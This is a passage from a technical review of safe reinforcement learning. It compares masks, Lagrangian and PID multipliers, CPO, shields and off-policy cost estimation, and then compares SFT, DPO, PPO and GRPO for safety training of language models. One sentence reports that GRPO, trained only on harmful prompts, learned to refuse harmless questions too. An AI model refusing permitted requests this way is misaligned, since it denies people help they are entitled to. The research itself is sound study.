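The earlier advantage of random replacement disappeared on the quadrotors and reversed on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues found the box mask unsuitable for this 2D quadrotor, whose actions were two separate thrusts, because the program often could not find a valid box. Besides the better masks, the new version of the task or the separate tuning of each method probably improved the results, since random replacement with continuous PPO also improved, from −0.39 to −0.25.

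In Seeker, agents trained with replacement often reached the goal during training but did much worse in testing. One such agent never reached the goal in its ten plotted test runs. Stolz and colleagues attribute the drop to testing the policy without its usual random variation. Good training results with replacement can therefore overstate how good the learned policy is.

Walker2D gives the clearest estimate of the performance cost. The ordinary PPO in the table scored almost nothing because each episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded the power limit. Without that limit, PPO scored 2,177.6, although only 0.05% of its actions would have been allowed. Compared with that score, returns under the limit were lower by about 236 with the ray mask, 734 with the generator mask and 1,943 with replacement. PPO with the ray mask reached 1,942 within the limit, so at least 1,707 of the points lost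 with replacement were learner shortfall. These figures are uncertain because individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask and 1,238 for unlimited PPO.

Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the safe set is a large enough share of all actions. In Seeker the share averaged 70%, and masking won. On the quadrotors it was 25% to 28%, and the methods tied. Walker2D is an exception, because masking won by a wide margin although only about 8% of actions were allowed. The number of dimensions may matter more there. With the generator mask, the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints, which probably explains why this mask did worse than the ray mask. The generator mask did better in an early test with only 12 numbers.

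Computing time also limits the choice. On Walker2D, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as training ordinary PPO. Replacement took 2.5 times as long, and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the team did not test it there.

These experiments change the ranking of mechanisms only for PPO. Stolz and colleagues expect the ray and generator masks to work with TD3 as well, but leave deriving its gradients to later work. Walter and colleagues have since adapted projection and the ray mask to SHAC. They look for a safeguard that preserves the gradient in every direction and intervenes as little as possible.

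## Constrained optimization with on-policy and off-policy learners

An algorithm for a constrained MDP starts without information about which actions are safe, unlike a mask or projection, so safety depends partly on the learner's own estimate of cost. Learners that estimate cost differently can therefore break the same constraint by different amounts. A learner may also get a higher return because it breaks the constraint more often, so return and cost have to be considered together.

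### From a budget to a price

Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian method combines them using a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push L toward minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than choose λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

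Algorithms approach this solution by alternating two steps. They improve the policy using the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step, and then adjust the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

The multiplier is the weight given to cost relative to return. It rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. A shortcut that adds 3 to the return and 1 to the cost is worth taking when the multiplier is 2, but not when it is 4.

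Every change in the penalty weight also changes the learner's reward. The convergence theorem by Oh and colleagues requires fixed rewards, so it does not cover this method.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the correct value of the Lagrange multiplier λ is 1, and each policy update lowers the expected cost by 10 × (λ − 1). The learner starts with an expected cost of 45 and updates λ with a step size of 0.05.

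| Policy update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cost | 45 | 35 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 38 |
| Cost with a proportional term | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls below the budget. It then takes several updates to come down, and meanwhile the learner gives up reward to avoid costs that the budget allows. By the time the multiplier is low enough, the cost is already rising back over the budget.

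In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this with control theory. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. They add a proportional term, based on the current excess, and a derivative term, based on how fast the cost is changing. The last row of the table adds only a proportional term, 0.05 times the current excess, and the swings soon shrink. A derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still within budget but climbing quickly.

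The benefit of this PID (proportional-integral-derivative) method has been hard to reproduce consistently. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on the Safety Gym benchmark, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant advantage over an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. Its comparison used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. On a task where a car drives to a goal, both methods earned a reward of 2.91. The PID method had a lower average cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but its cost exceeded 83 in the worst 1% of episodes, compared with 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

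Researchers are still redesigning the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods as special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that solving for the best multiplier exactly would not help because, with the policy held fixed, the solution jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the budget, even if the cost estimate is perfect. A standard smoothing method removes the jump but keeps the multiplier at zero until a violation occurs. The paper's multiplier changes smoothly and can start to rise while the policy is still within budget.

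The right size of the multiplier also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest multiplier up to which a learner kept more than 75% of its return. This was 1 in a task called DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler robot with a similar goal. A multiplier that barely affects return in one task can therefore reduce it severely in another. The same multiplier could also affect two learners differently on one task if they rescale rewards and costs differently. Stooke and colleagues proposed a way to make the method insensitive to such scales.

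### Constraining each update

CPO, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, needs no price that carries over from one update to the next. It estimates how a small change Δθ in the policy's parameters would affect return and cost, then solves

maximize g·Δθ, subject to J_c + b·Δθ ≤ d and distance(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost. The limit δ defines a trust region, within which the estimates should remain accurate. If no step in this region can satisfy the cost constraint, CPO takes a step solely to reduce cost.

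CPO applies the safety constraint at every update, so the learner does not have to wait for a penalty to increase. Its estimates are approximate and become unreliable if the trust region is large, but shrinking the trust region slows learning. CPO is an on-policy method because it needs fresh data from the current policy to estimate the gradients.

In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. CPO and related methods kept returns close to those of unconstrained learners but violated the constraints more, especially in tasks with many dimensions. Ranking the algorithms by return alone would therefore have favored CPO and related methods.

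### When the best policy has to randomize

The performance lost to a budget on average cost can also depend on the kind of policy a learner can represent. In the earlier one-step example, the budget is 0.5, the risky action has a cost of 1, and the safe action has no cost and no reward. If the risky action has a reward of 1, a policy that chooses each action half the time gets an average reward of 0.5, while a deterministic policy has to choose the safe action to stay within the budget and gets 0.

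No fixed multiplier λ can make a learner that always picks the highest-valued action use exactly the budget. The risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe one 0, so the learner takes the risky action when λ is below 1 and the safe one when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the values are equal, but the learner still picks one action. With λ at 0.9 and a step size of 0.4, the learner takes the risky action, exceeds the budget by 0.5 and raises λ to 1.1. It then takes the safe action, falls 0.5 below the budget and returns λ to 0.9. This cycle repeats, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

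The constraint gap in this example is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A stochastic learner can reach the best constrained return, so its measured cost is 0.5. A deterministic learner that stays within the budget has a measured cost of 1, and more training cannot remove the extra 0.5.

Value-based learners can recover the missing return in several ways. The greedy learner's two alternating policies already contain the solution, because choosing one of them at random for each episode gives the right average. Another option is to turn the values into probabilities with a softmax:

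P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ))

At λ = 1, the probability is 0.5 at any temperature τ. For a budget of 0.2, the multiplier settles slightly above 1, at 1 + τ ln 4.

A third option is to let the learner choose between mixtures as if each were a single action. A mixture that is half risky and half safe then counts as one action, and choosing it deterministically is optimal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this idea in their probabilistic shield and prove that the enlarged task always has an optimal deterministic policy.

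A method that tracks the remaining budget can still be too strict if it applies the limit to every episode separately. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses an example like this one to show that both a classic shield and the method in *Saute RL* would rule out the best policy. A classic shield blocks the risky action, and *Saute RL* rejects any episode whose cost exceeds 0.5. Both enforce a stricter constraint than the task requires, so part of their performance loss comes from a larger constraint gap.

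An optimal policy often needs little or no randomization. In a finite constrained MDP with one budget, under standard conditions, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. Randomization isn't needed if the best unconstrained policy is already within budget, or if the constraint is a fixed set of safe actions in each state. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy may be able to use up the budget exactly by adjusting its actions slightly, such as by driving a little faster or slower. TD3's deterministic policy might therefore explain a large measured loss in performance, but an experimenter would have to test this.

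### Why off-policy learners underestimate cost

PPO can adjust the multiplier using the average cost of the episodes it has just collected. SAC and TD3 learn mostly from data collected by older policies, so they usually rely on a critic to predict the current policy's cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows why these predictions tend to be too low.

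When the multiplier is positive, the learner looks for actions with a low estimated cost and so favors those that the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both truly cost 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 12 only if both are too high, and otherwise it is 8. Its average is

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 9

If the safety limit is 9.5, the policy exceeds it, but the learner's estimates fall below it on average, so the learner lowers the penalty. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for other states, which can spread the error. Off-policy data make the error worse because the critic has to evaluate actions that the older policies seldom took.

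An error in estimated cost can be more harmful than an equal error in estimated reward. Overestimating every reward value by 2 does not change which action ranks highest, but underestimating every cost value by 2 can make a policy that exceeds the budget appear to satisfy it. The multiplier then decreases when it should increase.

Replay data cause two further problems. If the program stores the combined reward r − λc, old entries reflect outdated values of λ. For example, a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 is stored as 1 when λ is 0, but should count as −2 once λ has risen to 3. Storing reward and cost separately solves this, but the stored states still come from older policies. Averaging the critic's predictions over these states can make the current policy look too dangerous if the older policies passed close to hazards that it avoids, or too safe if they were more cautious.

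The critic also needs time to adjust to each new policy. Until it does, the multiplier responds to an outdated cost estimate, which adds to the overshoot shown in the earlier table.

Off-policy learners need to convert the budget too, because their critics predict discounted costs. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use

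critic's budget = episode budget × (1 − γᵀ) / (T (1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. With 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, an episode budget of 25 becomes 2.5. A program that compared the critic's estimate with 25 would enforce a limit ten times too loose.

### Repairing the cost estimate

Wu and colleagues made two changes to SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier. They trained several cost critics and used the average prediction plus k times the standard deviation, so that uncertainty counts as extra cost. They also replaced the multiplier in the policy update with

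max(0, λ + κ (estimated cost − d))

where κ is a positive constant. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. It adds a term proportional to the current excess, as the PID method does.

They tested the resulting learner, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), with six random seeds on navigation and speed-limit tasks. Without the allowance for uncertainty (k = 0), it never learned to satisfy the constraint on two navigation tasks. Without the proportional term (κ = 0), its performance oscillated severely. With both, it earned about as much reward as the best on-policy method on each task, using far fewer than the 5 million samples those methods received. Giving the other off-policy learners more updates per step raised their rewards but did not make them safer, so too few updates alone did not explain their violations.

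No on-policy method satisfied the constraint on every task, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy data guarantee safety. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as the main cause of training violations in constrained reinforcement learning generally. Off-policy learning makes the problem worse but is not its only source.

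Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a program bid for advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 on the paper's scale and missed 17.3% of the targets. Two other methods brought in less and missed more targets: CUP, which is on-policy, brought in 96 and missed 19.5%, and SAC with a PID multiplier brought in 58 and missed 23.1%.

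### PPO and TRPO with the same budget

Much of the evidence comes from the Safety Gym benchmark, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur costs by touching hazards. Safety-Gymnasium adds tasks in which robots must run without exceeding a speed limit.

OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, provides results for many learners on these tasks. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* covers 20 algorithms on 14 tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and 10 million training steps. The table shows average returns, and average costs in parentheses, for PPO and TRPO with and without a Lagrangian multiplier.

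| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 2,337 (550) | 962 (14) | 2,047 (448) | 1,392 (11) |
| Walker2D, speed limit | 6,240 (903) | 2,982 (13) | 6,097 (914) | 3,207 (15) |
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 (958) | 3,262 (12) | 6,027 (933) | 3,042 (20) |
| Car to goal | 33.4 (58) | 13.3 (22) | 36.6 (56) | 27.0 (27) |
| Point robot to goal | 25.4 (56) | 13.0 (26) | 27.2 (46) | 18.5 (23) |

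PPO lost more return than TRPO in four of these five tasks. In the car task, PPO lost 20.1 points and TRPO lost 9.6, a difference of 10.5 points between two on-policy learners. The comparison is slightly uneven because TRPO's constrained cost was slightly over the budget and PPO's was under it. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.3 for PPO-Lagrangian's return in the car task.

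In some speed-limit tasks, the best safe return can be estimated from the reward formula. In the formula Li and colleagues give, the one-legged Hopper earns 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a negligible penalty for effort. At its speed limit of 0.7402, it earns about 1,740 points in 1,000 steps. The same calculation gives about 3,340 for Walker2D. The true maximum is slightly higher because the budget allows 25 steps above the limit. The next table shows how far each constrained learner fell short, again with costs in parentheses.

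| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO with PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 778 (14) | 27 (9) | 348 (11) | 561 (19) | 26 (13) |
| Walker2D | 358 (13) | 1,157 (14) | 133 (15) | 632 (10) | 1,265 (22) |

All average costs are within budget, so the differences in return do not come from extra violations. Adding PID control nearly eliminated PPO's shortfall on Hopper but more than tripled it on Walker2D. CPO had the smallest shortfall on Hopper and the largest on Walker2D. These reversals are uncertain because returns varied by hundreds of points between evaluations, but they do not support a single ranking of constrained learners.

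The estimate also shows that the measured performance loss can understate the constraint gap. A basic policy-gradient learner scored 3,218 on Hopper without a constraint, so the gap is at least about 1,480. PPO with PID scored only 624 points less than ordinary PPO because ordinary PPO was already at least 881 points below the score achievable without a constraint.

The eight navigation tasks were harder. On average, CPO exceeded the cost budget in all eight, TRPO-Lagrangian in six, and PPO-Lagrangian in five. In the car task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward at a lower cost than CPO, which earned 25.5 at a cost of 43. When a robot had to press buttons, most methods earned almost no reward, and many still exceeded the budget.

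Some reported costs are easy to misread. OmniSafe also tested versions of PPO and TRPO that end an episode once it has used up the budget. In several tasks, their cost was exactly 25, with a standard deviation of 0, because every test episode ended when the agent reached the limit, not because the agents had learned to stay within budget.

### On-policy and off-policy learners on the same roads

OmniSafe's table contains only on-policy learners. Li and colleagues compared one on-policy learner with four off-policy ones in a driving simulator. A car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. Each learner trained for 512,000 steps per scenario, with a cost budget close to zero, and then drove 2,000 test episodes. The table combines results from the three scenarios. A test episode was unsafe if the car crashed, left the road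 or broke a serious traffic rule.

| Learner | Collisions and road departures in training | Unsafe test episodes | Test episodes that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 14,179 | 15.6% | 0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 5.5% | less than 0.1% |
| CAL | 3,958 | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 2.5% | 16.4% |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

PPO was the least safe, although its multiplier did not depend on off-policy estimates. It trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the on-policy learners in OmniSafe's benchmark, and PPO generally needs more data than SAC. Li and colleagues ran each learner with only one seed and tested none without the constraint, so the results don't show how much the constraint reduced each learner's performance.

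An off-policy learner can explore with a different policy from the one it will deploy, so a learner that is safe in testing may have been unsafe in training. Li and colleagues propose COX-Q, which limits how far exploration may move toward expected violations. ORAC explores actions that might bring a high reward at a low safety cost. It was almost as safe as COX-Q in testing, but it had more than twice as many unsafe events in training. Nearly a sixth of its test drives also timed out, including 44% of those on the highway.

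In the navigation experiments, which used ten seeds, the on-policy learners stayed within budget but had much lower returns than the off-policy learners. COX-Q also finished within budget, so its higher return did not come from lasting violations. But early in training, its critics underestimated the rare costs, and it exceeded the budget in both training and testing. Experiments that removed parts of the method suggested that most of its improvement in return came from better critics, not from the exploration rule.

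### Shields and constrained learners on the same tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO with their probabilistic shield to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on six small tasks. In four of them, an agent crossed a grid with bombs or lava and could earn a total reward of at most 1. The probability of failure was limited to 5% for bombs and 1% for lava. Shielded PPO stayed within the limit throughout training and earned 1 or nearly 1. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to satisfy the constraint but earned clearly less. Since a policy within the limit could earn almost the maximum, the constraint gap was close to zero, and the reward these two algorithms lost was almost entirely shortfall.

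The shield used a known model of the dangers, which the other methods lacked. In a media-streaming task, the permitted probability of failure was 0.1%. Training lasted 25,000 steps, or 625 episodes of 40 steps, so an agent exactly at the limit would fail 0.6 times on average. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian could hardly measure such a small risk from experience. The result shows that a model is valuable when failures are rare, but not that shielding is better than constrained optimization when both have the same information.

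ProSh, the method in *PROSH*, replaces the known model with a learned cost critic. It adds a risk budget to the state, and the policy proposes two actions, their probabilities and a share of the budget for each. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the proposal needs more than the available budget, the shield mixes in a backup action with probability

p = (cost of proposal − budget) / (cost of proposal − cost of backup)

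In the earlier example, a policy that always proposes the risky action has a cost of 1, the backup costs 0 and the budget is 0.5. The shield therefore uses the backup with probability (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5, which gives the optimal mixture.

ProSh's safety depends on the accuracy of its backup critic. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 4. The proof that ProSh can approach the best constrained return covers only deterministic environments.

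The experiments used a version of TD3, with three seeds and 1 million steps per task. The comparisons included TD3-Lagrangian and two on-policy methods, CPO and FOCOPS.

| Task | Cost budget | ProSh's cost | ProSh's return compared with CPO and FOCOPS | TD3-Lagrangian's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 10 | always within budget | higher | over budget |
| Hopper, speed limit | 10 | always within budget | similar | over budget |
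| Point robot, circle | 10 | within budget after an early period | similar | over budget |
| Car, circle | 10 | within budget after an early period | very slightly lower | over budget |
| Point robot, goal | 5 | average within budget | lower | far over budget |
| Car, goal | 5 | average within budget | slightly lower | far over budget |

CPO and FOCOPS also exceeded the budget in most tasks, so their higher returns in the last three rows came with more violations. The method from *Saute RL*, combined with PPO, stayed within budget in both goal tasks but had very low returns. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) concludes that its method offered the best trade-off between safety and performance in these tests.

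The comparison between ProSh and TD3-Lagrangian comes closest to isolating the safety mechanism, but the two also differ in other ways. ProSh's policy can randomize between actions, while TD3's is deterministic. ProSh's cost critic also uses a different target to reduce underestimation. ProSh used learning rates chosen for each task, while TD3-Lagrangian mostly used OmniSafe's defaults. Giving TD3-Lagrangian the same cost critic, or a policy that can mix two actions, would show how much each difference contributed to its extra cost.

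## The same safety goal trained into language models by different algorithms

A shield can impose the same safe action set on every learner in a control task, but language models usually get their safety goal from example responses, a reward or a cost model, and each algorithm uses these differently. Every algorithm compared here directly adjusts a policy, which is the language model itself, choosing the next word or word fragment given the text so far. The earlier contrast between value-based and policy-gradient learners therefore doesn't apply.

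Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate fixed responses, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead score responses that the model has just generated. GRPO needs no critic, because it samples several responses to each prompt and compares them:

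advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A model could refuse every dangerous request and still solve math problems as well as before, so the constraint gap on a capability test such as mathematics should be close to zero. Almost all of any drop in the score after safety training is therefore learner shortfall.

### A Lagrangian constraint on a language model

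*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model learns from human judgments to predict how helpful a response is (R), and another to predict how harmful it is (C). PPO then trains the language model to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harm within a limit.

Training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. Half of this penalty counts as lost reward and half as added cost, and the program divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier. The result for each response is

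(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to the response. The penalty's weight therefore stays at β/2 however large the multiplier becomes.

Later methods change either the constraint or the learning algorithm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average harm with a high-probability guarantee, while SafeDPO solves the original constrained problem with supervised learning. Comparing SafeDPO with Safe RLHF on the same preference data would nearly isolate the effect of the learning algorithm.

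### How much depends on the safety data

Some of the best-known evidence of lost capability comes from a single algorithm, SFT. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied it to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs dangerous questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with accuracy averaged over three math and science tests.

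| Safety training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

With the same learner, accuracy fell by 30.9 points on DirectRefusal and 7.1 on the other dataset. But DirectRefusal also made the model much safer, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy would be lost with each dataset at the same level of safety. DirectRefusal's short thoughts may not explain the larger loss, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

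Accuracy can also fall without any gain in safety. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only 1 point on GPQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, which made them closer to what the trained model would have written itself.

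### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Three studies trained the same base models with several algorithms. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that has no critic and limits the size of updates as PPO does. Both used the prompts from the safety dataset STAR-1. The paper also compared SFT with contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a preference method, on the R2D-R1 dataset. The table shows the share of dangerous requests refused on AIR-Bench and the average score on four math and science tests.

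| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refusals | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5 | 40% | 67.7 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5 | 51% | 68.1 |
| REINFORCE++, STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9 | 58% | 68.5 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6 | 43% | 59.9 |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 41% | 52.0 | 55% | 64.9 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 25% | 52.7 | 29% | 64.7 |

REINFORCE++ made both models safer than SFT did and left them with higher average reasoning scores. However, the reasoning advantage was only 1.4 points for one model and 0.4 for the other, and the Qwen model did slightly better on GPQA with SFT. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning, since switching SFT from STAR-1 to R2D-R1 lowered the average reasoning scores by 3.9 and 8.2 points.

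The learners also received different information. SFT imitated the STAR-1 responses, while REINFORCE++ learned from scores given by a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The comparison matched the prompts, but the paper does not report matching the computation.

Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT harms reasoning by making the model explore fewer possibilities. They measured the model's uncertainty after words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in solutions to AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 bits with SFT but only to 3.00 with REINFORCE++. But accuracy on AIME24 rose slightly with SFT, from 46.3% to 46.9%, so the drop in uncertainty did no visible harm there.

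Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled of the three comparisons, reported in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They started from one version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct that already had brief SFT on reasoning examples, then trained it further with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same 2,000 prompts and matched computation. They repeated this with five proportions of harmful prompts to compare whole trade-off curves instead of models that happened to reach different levels of safety. They measured safety as resistance to four kinds of attack, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and usefulness as willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

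GRPO gave the best trade-off. When it completed its reasoning, the GRPO model resisted one attack, PAIR, 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the SFT model. Raising the proportion of harmful prompts had little effect on the SFT and DPO models. GRPO also reportedly preserved performance on unrelated tasks better than SFT and DPO, and sometimes improved it.

In this study, the comparison between DPO and GRPO is more informative than the one with SFT, because DPO ranked responses with the same reward that GRPO maximized, while SFT copied eight responses per prompt from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A version of GRPO without reasoning did better on average than SFT with reasoning, but worse under an attack called GCG. In early runs that used only harmful prompts, GRPO learned to give short refusals to everything, including harmless questions, because nothing in the reward discouraged this.

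### When reinforcement learning loses as much

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result. It compares an SFT model trained on STAR-1 with PPO and GRPO models whose reward was a single judgment of whether a response was safe. The table shows the drop in each model's average score on five math, coding and knowledge tests, and its average safety score.

| Size | Loss, SFT | Loss, PPO | Loss, GRPO | Safety, SFT | Safety, PPO | Safety, GRPO |
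|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.49 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| 7 billion | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.75 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| 14 billion | 4.65 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 82.1 |

At 7 billion parameters, the three algorithms reduced performance by about the same amount. PPO caused the largest single drop, from 39.8% to 31.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. Jia and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model, but in their experiment SFT on STAR-1 did not lower average reasoning performance. Much of SFT's loss in the later study came from coding and general knowledge, which Jia and colleagues did not test. An algorithm's estimated performance loss can therefore depend on which capabilities the experimenter measures.

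At 14 billion parameters, PPO and GRPO lost much less capability than SFT, but they also had lower safety scores. Most of the gap in safety scores between PPO and SFT came from a test of whether the model's reasoning correctly identifies the danger, where PPO scored 12% to SFT's 57%. On the safety of final answers in the same benchmark, PPO was slightly ahead, 98% to 97%. A designer could therefore conclude that PPO preserved more capability at equal safety, but only if they judge safety by final answers alone.

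The ranking of the reinforcement learning methods also changed with model size. PPO had a higher safety score than GRPO and DPO at 7 billion parameters and a lower one than both at 14 billion. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar dependence on scale outside safety training, in models that reason about images. SFT did better on weaker models and was competitive with little data, while reinforcement learning gained more from larger models and more data.

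### Why a smaller shift might preserve more

The leading explanation for an advantage of reinforcement learning concerns how far training moves the model from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions q and p over responses y is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q favors responses that were improbable under p.

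Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with a brief refusal 30% of the time, a long refusal 10% of the time, and a harmful answer 60% of the time. Policy-gradient training that rewards both refusals equally can preserve their ratio, so the model ends at 75% brief and 25% long. Its divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.4) = 0.92. SFT on examples that contain only long refusals moves the model toward 100% long refusals, where the divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both methods would eliminate the harmful answer, but SFT would change the model more.

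*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version of this under idealized conditions. If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for others, then sampling from a model and keeping only its correct responses gives the distribution closest to the model's own among those with only correct responses. Policy-gradient learning repeats a step like this, and it converges to the policy closest to the starting model among the best policies the model can represent.

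They then tested whether a smaller shift means less forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and GRPO, and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks and got almost no worse at the unrelated ones, while models trained with SFT improved on the new tasks but lost some of their older skills. The divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment it accounted for 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed.

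The image experiment also showed that SFT does not inherently cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The network had to label even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels that required the smallest shift, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

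### Evidence for and against the KL explanation

These KL experiments help identify which feature of reinforcement learning limits forgetting, though none of them trained for safety. On the science task, a version of REINFORCE that learned only from its own correct responses forgot roughly as little as GRPO did. SimPO, a preference method that learns from fixed good and bad responses, behaved like SFT. Learning from the model's current responses seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

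Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with larger models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT gained 11.1 points but lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks, including two safety tests. GRPO gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

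Their results also challenge the simple form of the explanation. One version of SFT used only correct responses from the original model, which in theory should require the smallest shift, but it still caused severe forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. In theory, the model matches the ideal distribution, but in practice repeated training on a limited set of responses may push it much further from the original model. Chen and colleagues also report that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

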